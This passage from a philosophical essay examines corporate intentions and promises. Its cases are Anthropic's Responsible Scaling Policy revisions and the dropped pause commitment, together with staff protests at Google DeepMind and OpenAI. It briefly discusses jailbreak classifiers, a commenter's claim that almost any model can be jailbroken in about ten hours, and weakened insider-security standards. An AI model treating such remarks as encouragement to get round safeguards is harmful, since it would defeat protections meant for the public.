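Now suppose the chief executive tells a conference, "We will also delay any model that could help someone attack a power grid." The executives have never discussed this. On Bratman's theory, the chief executive may intend it but the company does not, unless its rules let the chief executive make such policies alone. A rule is a practice that people endorse, so the company's official documents don't settle what its rules are. If staff regularly treat the chief executive's public statements as policy, and managers think they should, then making such statements is one of the company's procedures for setting policy.

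Ludwig lets spokespeople explain a group's position in their own words, but he also thinks they can speak for themselves, even from the same podium. The chief executive's job is to speak for the company, but here the company has no position to convey. In an early paper on group speech, from 1984, Justin Hughes required only that the group not object to what a member says for it. On his account, the other executives' silence after the conference might help make the promise the company's. Ludwig replies that people can speak in a group's interests without representing it, so to speak for the group they need its authorisation.

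That authority can change without a formal decision. Ludwig imagines a village whose rules allow a woman to become the police spokesperson. When one does, everyone else is appalled and turns to a man instead, so he is the spokesperson in practice even though she holds the role under the rules. If the example company kept acting on its chief executive's unapproved promises, the chief executive could gain authority in the same way, though one speech would not be enough. The official listening to that speech cannot easily tell which promises were approved by a vote.

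### Intentions without reasons

Roth doubts that something is an intention just because it functions as one. A person's intention is one of many attitudes, and the others usually supply a reason that makes sense of it. A company has few such attitudes, if any. Bratman can point to the attitudes of the people who work there and say that institutional intentions are a distinct kind. But those people may have incompatible reasons, as at the medical supply company. Anscombe identified intentions by asking why someone was acting, and that company might have no answer if asked why it was sending the supplies. Bratman is happy to accept this. A divided organisation may get more done if its members don't have to agree on their reasons.

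Brown objects that we need to know an organisation's reasons before we can praise or blame it. Two companies may adopt the same green policy, one to help the environment and the other to attract green customers, and only the first deserves praise for helping the environment. On Bratman's account, a decision can include an aim, such as sending supplies *in order to relieve suffering*, which then guides how people carry it out. But Brown describes an oil company that decides to reduce its activity in a river delta to protect birds, and makes sure that the birds benefit, only because green investors are checking. The company's stated aim guides what it does but is not its real reason.

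The example company might write "to prevent biological weapons" into its policy and test its safeguards carefully because its customers ask to see the results. As long as they ask, it will behave much like a company that cares about preventing such weapons. The difference will appear when a rival launches and the same customers want the model immediately. Brown suggests that a record of accepting lower profits for a goal can reveal a company's real reasons. Bratman could perhaps use this evidence too, since such a record consists largely of earlier decisions. However, a young company won't have much of a record.

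Brown also argues that Bratman can't explain what evidence an organisation has. It can't be everything that any member knows. If only a harasser and his victim know about the harassment, and neither reports it, their university department plausibly has no evidence of it. But it can't just be whatever the organisation's procedures admit, or an oil company could get rid of its evidence for climate change by refusing to consider it. Executives who told their testers not to send them bad results would be trying something similar. Their company's procedures might then never produce a delay, and Bratman's theory alone couldn't explain why this counts as ignoring evidence the company had.

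### Amending the policy by the book

The example company has an institutional intention to delay if the executives adopted the policy through the accepted procedure and the policy still guides people's work. This is true even if most of the staff privately want a release, as long as they comply.

Whoever can amend the policy under the company's procedures can change the company's intention. If a majority is enough, two executives can vote on Monday to drop the policy, and by Tuesday the company may intend to release the model. Nobody has broken a procedural rule, and the company is not failing to do what it intends, because the new intention has replaced the old one.

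Commercial pressure therefore has to change only the votes that count, and how long the policy lasts depends on how many votes it takes to amend it. Suppose the threat from the two customers gives each executive a 30% chance of favouring repeal, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of the three favour it is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%.

If amendments had to be unanimous, the chance of one passing would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. The real difference would probably be smaller, because the executives hear from the same customers and from each other.

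A unanimity requirement offers little protection if a majority can remove it. Two executives could vote to allow amendments by majority, then use the new rule to drop the policy, following the correct procedure at each step. A chief executive who can replace the head of safety, or choose when to hold the vote, also has more power than a single vote provides. This is one reason to give a board or trust outside management some control over amendments.

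The procedure can also gradually disappear, because it exists only while people follow and endorse it. Suppose the chief executive skips the vote on a minor release, then on another, and nobody objects because both models are harmless. When a dangerous model comes along and the head of safety demands a vote, colleagues may no longer think the company has a rule requiring one.

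## Promise or current policy: Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

On Bratman's account, a company that repeals its safety policy by the correct procedure has replaced one intention with another. An official who relied on the policy may still feel that the company has gone back on its word. It has done so only if publishing the policy amounted to a promise, since people often state an intention without promising to keep it.

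### Reports, avowals and pledges

In *The Birth of Ethics* (2018), Pettit distinguishes three ways of telling people what you intend. One is to report your intention as if you were observing yourself from outside. If a friend asks whether you are coming to her party, you might say, "Knowing me, I'll probably turn up." If you then stay at home, you have two excuses. You can say that you misread your own mind and never meant to go, or that you meant to go but changed your mind.

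If you say "I'm coming", your friend will normally take you to be avowing an intention. You are speaking as the person who decides whether you go, so you can't later excuse yourself by saying you were mistaken about what you intended, though you can say you changed your mind. If you pledge to come, for example by saying "You can count on me", you give up that excuse too, but a broken leg would still be a good reason not to go.

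People who make a pledge give up excuses so that others will believe them. If you pledge to a friend that you will go out and then stay at home, you damage your reputation more than if you had only reported that you intended to go, so your friend can infer that you are serious. Pettit thinks you can pledge an intention but not a belief, because new evidence might always change what you believe. A company could therefore pledge to delay a dangerous model but not to keep believing that the delay is wise, and its pledge would still stand if it changed its mind about that.

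The example company's customers can't tell from the words "We will delay release" alone whether it is avowing an intention or making a pledge. Asking an executive what happens if the company changes its mind would help. An executive who answers "Then we'd publish a new policy" has only avowed an intention.

### Promises by companies

In *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations* (2016), Stephanie Collins and Holly Lawford-Smith argue that organised groups can have the same kinds of obligations as individuals, such as keeping promises, not causing harm and helping people in need. They also argue that these obligations count for as much in what a group ought to do overall as they do for an individual. If so, a company that has promised a delay can't release itself by holding a vote, any more than a person can by changing their mind. But its promise is no stronger than a person's. Someone who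 has promised to meet you for lunch should miss it to take an injured stranger to hospital, and a company might be right to break a promise if keeping it would make a catastrophe more likely.

A promise also needs a recipient, who can hold the speaker to it or release them from it. A policy on a website has no obvious recipient. The example company might have made a promise to officials if it offered them the policy as a reason not to regulate, or to an engineer if a recruiter used the policy to persuade the engineer to join. It is harder to see what the company promised a stranger who finds the page three years later.

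Companies usually reserve the right to change their policies. This weakens a promise but doesn't necessarily make it meaningless. A father who tells his daughter that they will go to the zoo on Saturday "unless something comes up" has broken his promise if he stays home to watch a good film on television. His exception covers only some reasons, even though he never listed them.

### The commitment from 2023 to 2025

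Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

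Anthropic has described its Responsible Scaling Policy in several ways. The original announcement, which a reader reposted on a forum as *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, called it "a series of technical and organizational protocols". That sounds like a set of internal procedures, but the reader congratulated the company on "making good commitments". A year later, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called it a framework for managing risks. The strongest description is in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), which calls the 2023 policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable.

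Part of that commitment was to meet standards that did not yet exist. Anthropic had specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely unspecified, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models. It also suspected that it could not meet some of the later standards alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then.

Anthropic has always been able to amend the policy. Under the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed.

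Anthropic revised the policy three times before 2026, and each version kept the commitment to pause. Version 2.0, in October 2024, removed a good deal of detail. Instead of specifying certain tests in advance, Anthropic would make a case that each model was far enough from the danger thresholds. It replaced lists of particular safeguards with descriptions of what the safeguards had to achieve. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it had decided that this ability didn't require them at the level it had first considered. The company often explained that detailed rules went out of date, but it is also harder for outsiders to show that a company has broken a general rule.

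Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also dropped a smaller commitment, which was to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic developed models at the level below. Anthropic now judged that this added needless complexity.

Version 2.2 followed in May 2025, the same month Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which included protection against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The old version had explicitly exempted the company from guarding against only some sophisticated insiders who were working for a state. The new one exempted it from guarding against any sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that novices were more likely to get help with biological weapons through a jailbreak than through a theft. That may be right, but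 the company also narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it.

### What version 3.0 removed and what replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, the company says its earlier policy had committed it to keeping the risks from its models acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It now says it can't make that commitment alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

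The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two are close for models that could help novices make known kinds of biological weapon, and Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation for these. They diverge for models that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic says developers of such models should be able to argue convincingly that neither the most powerful states nor a company's own chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development and better testing, but does not guarantee that these will be enough.

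Anthropic now sets out its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that are explicitly "not hard commitments". It will grade itself on them publicly, and will try not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it can't achieve it. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and includes a review of that assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own AI. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add less danger because other companies' models exist, the board and the trust must both approve the report, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

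Some commitments to delay remain in an appendix on competitors. If Anthropic is developing a highly capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. In February Anthropic defined "highly capable" as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

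In these situations, a delay sets a company back relatively little. A company with a clear lead can wait for a while without losing it, and a company whose rivals are all careful has no reckless competitor to worry about. A similar rule might still require the example company to delay for three months, because its rival has good safeguards, but it would not if the rival's safeguards were poor.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April, stated explicitly that the company might also pause in other circumstances. Version 3.2, later that month, let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons to depend on whether a model can stand in for a scarce world-class specialist. Under the current wording, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing"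 to make its models safer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company paused that release in November.

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It clarified when the company would consider AI to have begun dramatically accelerating its own development. Models would not cross that threshold if AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic admits in its changelog that the threshold has proved difficult to define, which lends some support to its complaint that rigid rules are hard to write. The company also stopped giving fully unredacted Risk Reports to all its regular-clearance staff, and now gives them to at least 200 people. None of these revisions restored the 2023 commitment.

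### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and defends it at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025.

He says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. None of these aims requires an unbreakable commitment. A company may work hard on safeguards simply to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it has publicly linked to safety. Another supporter likewise argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary action by companies isn't enough, and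 expected the policies to make regulation easier.

METR's original proposal included an escape clause. A developer that thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous, and had exhausted other ways to prevent it, could continue its own work in some scenarios. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its work was no longer safe. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's policy always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made commitments it couldn't later drop, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

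Karnofsky's main complaint about the old policy is that it distorted how the company judged its own models. The higher safety levels seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without something like a pause, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company". He felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable judgement, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

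The example company's chief executive faced the same temptation when looking again at borderline test results after a call from two customers. Removing the penalty for an unwelcome finding makes honest findings more likely, but it also removes much of their purpose. A school that abolished its pass mark to stop cheating would get more accurate results, but it could no longer fail anyone.

Karnofsky also thinks that pausing alone would be a mistake in today's conditions. Some competitors close behind Anthropic would treat a pause as an opportunity, and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. A leading company is also more credible when it proposes that everyone slow down. And a pause might not alarm anyone, and might just make the company look deluded, because being unable to show that a model is safe is far from being able to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated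 its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

He thinks there could be good reasons to pause alone in future, and has a private document on what they might be, but he doubts that he can specify them well enough in advance to justify a commitment. He also didn't want Anthropic to wait to change the old policy until it required a pause, because abandoning it then would have shown other companies that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. This is a fair point about timing, though critics could say that other companies learned much the same lesson from the change in February, only a little earlier.

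### How the policy coordinated work on jailbreaks

Karnofsky's best evidence for such policies concerns jailbreaks. Anthropic wanted to stop its models helping novices make chemical and biological weapons, so its researchers developed classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Karnofsky thinks they prioritised this work largely because of the policy.

Once the classifiers were built, engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and cheap, and install improved versions. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked harmless requests, decide which customers deserved an exemption, and make sure that partner companies offering the same models applied the same rules. These people worked in different departments, reported to different managers, and disagreed about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer met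 them regularly and could point to the policy as a clear statement of what the company was trying to achieve. Karnofsky believes that without the policy, some people would have prioritised the work and others would not, and the protection would have been weak.

The policy functioned as an intention in Bratman's sense. It settled a question, so people in several departments could plan around the answer. It also made people hesitate to weaken the safeguards. When Anthropic activated them, it published a report explaining why it thought they were good enough, and staff who later considered a change often pointed out that they would have to justify it in the next update.

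The results on security were more mixed. The policy led to a concerted effort to protect model weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, but employees disagreed about which thieves they were trying to stop. Karnofsky worries that this effort drew attention away from duller improvements that would have protected the company more broadly. He also isn't sure that the work on jailbreaks was worth the effort. A commenter on his essay, who reports having spent only about five hours thinking about the subject, estimates that somebody could still jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours' work, which would do little to deter a person seriously trying to build a biological weapon.

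The coordination broke down at ASL-4, the next level. Its requirements seemed so remote that staff could either gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope they would not need to meet the standard soon. Karnofsky concludes that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as he runs five kilometres faster when aiming for a personal record than for a world record. This is a good argument for setting achievable goals for safeguards, but a weaker one against a commitment to pause. A company can always pause, and the commitment covered the case in which it could not achieve the safeguards.

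### The critics and the replies

The commenter who doubts the work on jailbreaks also says that Anthropic employees had described the policy more than a dozen times as tying the company to the mast. By this account, when the commenter complained that Anthropic had broken an apparent promise not to push AI capabilities forward, employees would reply that any such promise was vague, but that the policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Some also said that Anthropic aimed to resist state-backed hackers and would pause if it failed. The commenter thought this goal was plainly out of reach and predicted that the company would change the standard before having to meet it.

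Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee whom the commenter quotes, replied that he had been disputing a claim that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. He hadn't said that the company would never change the conditions. He added that he had always expected such policies to work by leading to regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely, so the new version relies on transparency instead.

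A critic answered that the policy had left out its most important condition, that Anthropic's leaders would still think a pause was a good idea. If they didn't, the critic argued, they would change the policy, and a policy that the company can change at any time is not a commitment. The critic thought it would have been more honest to describe the policy as an internal document shared for transparency. Another reply was that Anthropic could have written that it would pause only if other companies made similar commitments, if that was what it meant.

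Karnofsky denies that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. He wants changes to face some resistance, but thinks people should judge each one on its merits rather than assume that loosening a commitment is bad. However, a slow process doesn't help someone who relied on the commitment if it can still be removed. The slowness shows that the policy was stable in Bratman's sense, but that doesn't make it a promise.

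Other people in the discussion had expected details to change, but they had thought the commitment to pause was the main point and did not expect it to disappear. One said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that other projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would have expected the same here. He guessed that there was some truth to the claims that people had relied on the commitment, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what, or who had changed their plans because of it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the change, raises the related question of how much Anthropic benefited from people's reactions to its promises.

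Another objection is to the picture of a careful developer surrounded by careless ones. A commenter argued that a careful company stops being careful if it moves as fast as it can to keep up with a careless one. The same commenter compared recommending safeguards that you don't adopt yourself to preaching veganism while eating meat. Karnofsky accepts that regulators may decide that companies' statements about safety mean little. But he says regulators may also conclude that they can't leave safety to the companies, and he thinks both conclusions are mostly true.

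### An avowal of the pause and a pledge about procedure

Anthropic's text did more than report the company's intentions. It set out what the company would do, so Anthropic could not later have said that it had misread its own intentions. It is harder to settle whether Anthropic also gave up the excuse of having changed its mind.

The phrase "public commitment" suggests that Anthropic promised to pause. So does the policy's purpose, because a rule about pausing is useful mainly when a company would rather not pause. But Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the commitment, as even the commenter who complained about employees' assurances agrees. Anthropic therefore seems to have declared an intention to pause and made a pledge about procedure. It pledged to follow the policy while it was in force and to change it only openly, through its board. The critics do not accuse the company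 of skipping those steps.

The trip to the zoo suggests a stronger reading, that Anthropic implicitly pledged not to drop the pause because pausing had become expensive. A right to revise a policy as you learn more may not cover every reason for revising it. People could reasonably have expected Anthropic to correct a badly designed test, but not to change its mind for that kind of reason. But if Anthropic also warned in the policy that it might withdraw when competitors made no similar commitments, as Karnofsky says, then it had mentioned something close to the reason it eventually gave, and the stronger reading is hard to support from the text alone.

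Employees' private assurances could turn the avowal into a company pledge only if those employees were speaking for the company. On Ludwig's account, a spokesperson needs a role that both the company and its audience recognise. A researcher chatting at a party doesn't have one, though a recruiter discussing the policy with a candidate comes closer. An employee who says "You should hold us to this" without speaking for the company may still have made a personal pledge, perhaps to object if the company backs out.

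A company can also owe people something without having promised it. If Anthropic's managers knew that staff routinely described the policy as binding, and let them continue, they helped create an expectation they should have corrected. The evidence for this is limited, mostly one commenter's memories and a quotation whose meaning Hubinger disputes. Karnofsky's admission that Anthropic was responsible for the impression carries more weight, because it counts against the side he is defending.

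Anthropic also changed the policy before it had to pause. If the policy was a pledge, changing it early still broke the pledge. If you promise to drive a friend to the airport on Saturday and cancel on Wednesday, you have still let them down, though less badly than if you hadn't turned up. If Anthropic had only stated an intention, others could ask for little more than early notice and an explanation.

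### How much of the change was commercial pressure

Anthropic gives several non-financial reasons for the change. It says that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company could not meet the highest standards by itself. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

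One way to test these reasons is to ask whether Anthropic would have made the same change if pausing had no downside for the company. Ambiguous thresholds would still have been a nuisance, and staff might still have spent too much time on model weights and too little on ordinary security. But the other reasons look much weaker. If no safeguard can stop state hackers, the old policy implied a long pause, which is a problem only if a long pause is expensive or harmful. Staff felt pressure to find that models were below the thresholds because the opposite finding would have damaged the company. Karnofsky says slowing down might have been a good idea if Anthropic could have been sure everyone else would do the same.

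Competition was therefore essential to the case for the change, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders were after money. They argue that a company that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research or influence the rest of the industry, which would make AI more dangerous. They may be sincere, and even right. But an executive who cared only about revenue could use the same argument word for word, and it would justify keeping up with competitors almost whatever those competitors did. Bratman's advice to people with a special reason to distrust their own judgement seems to apply here. One commenter complained that hardly anybody in the discussion had mentioned how much money the people defending the change stood to make.

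Karnofsky says openly that he wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", and he believes a company that gave business needs almost no weight would stop being competitive. He also denies that a sudden crisis prompted the change. He had been arguing for it for a year, and did not think the risk from current models was high. So Anthropic was probably responding to a burden it expected to face within a couple of years rather than one it already faced.

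### What happened, on each of the five accounts

On the summative view, the commitment ended when too few people still intended to pause, whether or not that coincided with version 3.0. The employees who talked about the mast apparently did intend to pause, while Karnofsky had wanted a different policy since early 2025. If only the leaders' intentions count, the commitment may have ended before the announcement, when a few people changed their minds.

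Bratman's account of small groups best fits the people working on jailbreaks, who adjusted their plans to one another and could see that others were doing their part. It fits the commitment to pause less well, because staff who hoped the higher standards would not soon apply had little reason to expect their colleagues to stop work once those standards did apply.

On Gilbert's account, the board could cancel the commitment on everyone's behalf if the staff had accepted its authority to do so. Employees who knew about the amendment procedure when they joined had probably accepted that authority. An employee who joined after hearing from colleagues that the policy was unbreakable has a better claim not to have done so.

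If Anthropic is an agent in its own right, it revised one of its goals to fit its beliefs about competitors. It could instead have kept the goal and adjusted its findings about its models. A company that votes separately on each condition of its policy is always tempted to do this. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic gave up the rule partly to avoid that temptation.

On Bratman's theory of institutions, Anthropic replaced its intention when it adopted version 3.0. But a published policy expresses an institutional intention only if it shapes what people do. The ASL-3 standard clearly did so for about two years. The commitment to pause at higher levels may not have, since Karnofsky describes staff trying long shots and hoping for more time rather than preparing to stop. If it did not, the public commitment that Anthropic withdrew was to a pause it had never quite intended as an institution.

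## Whether employees share the commitment and can contest a change

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which some of its employees had described to outsiders as binding. Other employees had probably never thought much about it. Whether an employee has grounds to complain about such a change depends partly on how they had regarded the commitment.

### The physicist and the space race

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a physics student whose funding comes from the space race. She does research on rockets and satellites and teaches undergraduates, and she would never have gone into the field without the money. Her job exists because of the space race and her work helps her country to win it, but she is not trying to win it herself.

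An employee can work under a safety policy without sharing the intention behind it. Suppose the example company's policy leads it to hire an engineer to make the safeguards run faster. If the engineer would do the same job for anyone who wanted faster software, they are merely working under the policy. A salesperson who tells customers to wait because the policy requires it is more involved. They are going along with the policy, because they know what it demands and act on that, whatever they think of it. A tester who intends that the company hold the model back, and who would take over a sick colleague's tests to make sure it does, shares the intention.

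The difference would show if the executives quietly stopped applying the policy. The tester would notice and try to do something about it. The salesperson would go back to promising launch dates as soon as their manager allowed it, and the engineer might not find out until somebody cut the budget.

People can be wrong about whether they share their organisation's aim. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, quotes a researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, who had long felt "a pride in doing AI for good". After Google signed a deal with the Pentagon, the researcher realised that the military might use this work in ways that harmed people. They had thought they shared an aim with the company, but their position turned out to be more like the physicist's, except that it bothered them.

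### Objecting, arguing and leaving

*Groups and Second-Person Competence* (Knudsen, 2025) borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall that helps separate two kinds of protest. If you are standing on my foot, I might point out that moving would reduce the suffering in the world, a reason anybody could give you. Or I might demand that you get off, which gives you a reason only if I have a claim on you. An employee who accuses the company of breaking its commitment is making a demand and needs standing to do so. An employee who argues that the commitment should change is offering reasons a journalist could also offer, though the employee may have a better claim to a hearing. An employee can also leave without making any demand.

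The five accounts disagree about what an employee is entitled to do, apart from any legal rights.

| Account | Objecting to a breach | Arguing for a change | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summative view | No special standing | Each colleague they persuade counts | Free to go, but this alters the count |
| Bratman on small groups | Only if there is also a promise or something similar | Yes, because people who share an intention bargain over the details | Free to go, unless they led others to rely on them |
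| Gilbert | Yes, if they are a party to the commitment | Yes, and a change may need their agreement | Needs agreement, which an employment contract usually gives |
| Group agent | They can point out an inconsistency, but have a claim only if the company's procedures give them one | Through whatever channels inform the company's judgements | Free to go, and the company's intention survives |
| Bratman on institutions | They can criticise a breach of a rule that people there accept | Only if the procedures give them a hearing | Free to go |

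Gilbert's account gives employees the most standing to object, even if they don't care about the policy themselves. If the physicist's counterpart at the example company openly accepted the executives' authority to make policy, she has as much standing to rebuke them for ignoring the policy as the most enthusiastic tester does. But an employee who resigns in the agreed way is no longer a party to the commitment. They can still complain about what the company did while they worked there, or about a promise a recruiter made to them, but they have a weaker claim about later breaches.

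Employees who stay may also need to justify their choice. According to the encyclopedia, Sarah Stroud has suggested that taking part in a shared activity gives people a moral permission that can outweigh some of their duties to outsiders. This might excuse a tester who keeps working on the safeguards instead of warning the public, but probably not if many lives depended on the warning.

Knudsen adds that a demand on a company differs from a demand on the people who work there. If a company owes you an apology, apologies from individual employees aren't enough, because the demand has to go through the company's decision-making process. A sympathetic manager therefore can't satisfy an employee who objects to a release unless the manager can get the decision reopened.

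### Google from Maven to the Pentagon deal

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,100 employees signed a letter against it, and more than a dozen resigned, according to Asaro, who supported them. The Week's *Project Maven* reports that the number of signatures later passed 4,000.

Google had no published rule against such work, so the signatories appealed instead to an understanding of what kind of company it was, citing its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in a passage quoted by Common Dreams (2018). They also asked for a new commitment that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* quotes their warning that Maven would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent", an indirect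 reference to their bargaining power. Signing was much less risky than resigning, which meant giving up a salary and probably some shares.

Google first defended the work as "non-offensive", then said it would not renew the contract. On 7 June it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, didn't specify how anyone would hold Google to the principles.

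The principles allowed later protesters to accuse Google of breaking its own commitments, which employees in 2018 could not do. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter saying that Google's military contracts violated the principles (TIME, summarised in Slashdot's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts*). They also had reason to fear for their jobs, because Google had fired staff a month earlier after sit-ins over its contract with Israel. Protesters called those dismissals "clearly retaliatory" (Berger, 2024).

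On 4 February 2025 Google removed its prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement but later said that "nothing's changed about our principles", Transformer reports. After the removal, however, employees could no longer say that a weapons contract broke Google's own rules, only that Google ought to have such rules.

The next protest reflected this, appealing more to conscience than to a company text. In April 2026 more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse classified military work (AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026)). They wrote that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its worst uses (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026)). Google signed anyway, allowing "any lawful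 purpose". The contract includes a statement that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this does not bind the Pentagon.

Alex Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a different approach, in which Turner, a research scientist, appealed to a pledge made by individuals. Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, had promised in 2018 not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to fight for the staff, and used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for binding limits and a review body. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. Turner left after Google signed the Pentagon deal, and argued that colleagues who had made the pledge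 had three honest options: explain how staying was consistent with it, say they no longer held it, or quit. Dean left in August, though Turner knows of no public evidence that the deal was the reason.

Resignations continued in October. Sofia Liguori had joined DeepMind to do peaceful work, routing power through the electricity grid, but she told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people. The BBC spoke to several others who had resigned or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

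The 2018 protest had one lasting effect, which was to weaken some Pentagon officials' trust in Google. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March 2026 that these officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped Maven under pressure from its staff. They worried that it might back out again, even though it had since deleted the principles that the protest produced.

### OpenAI's staff and their shares

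OpenAI's staff have shown more power, though not always on the side of caution. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid. Within days more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. They accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission, and said it had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with that mission. Both sides appealed to the same published mission, which was too vague to settle the dispute.

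The staff had a financial interest in what their letter demanded. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft had also offered them jobs, so their threat to leave carried little risk for them and was easy to believe. Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors left.

In 2024, departing OpenAI staff had a financial reason to keep quiet. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control very advanced AI, resigned in May, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Few people who left before them had been so open. It emerged that month that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that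 OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He estimated that the shares he could lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After an outcry, Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would not take back shares that anyone had already earned and released most former employees from the terms.

Kokotajlo acted on private conscience, at great personal sacrifice, and the result was more freedom for former employees to speak. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind tried to extend that freedom with the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that prevented criticism about risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They didn't ask any company to keep or change a particular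 safety policy. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously, which suggests they thought they had something to lose. California later passed a law giving some protection to whistleblowers at AI companies.

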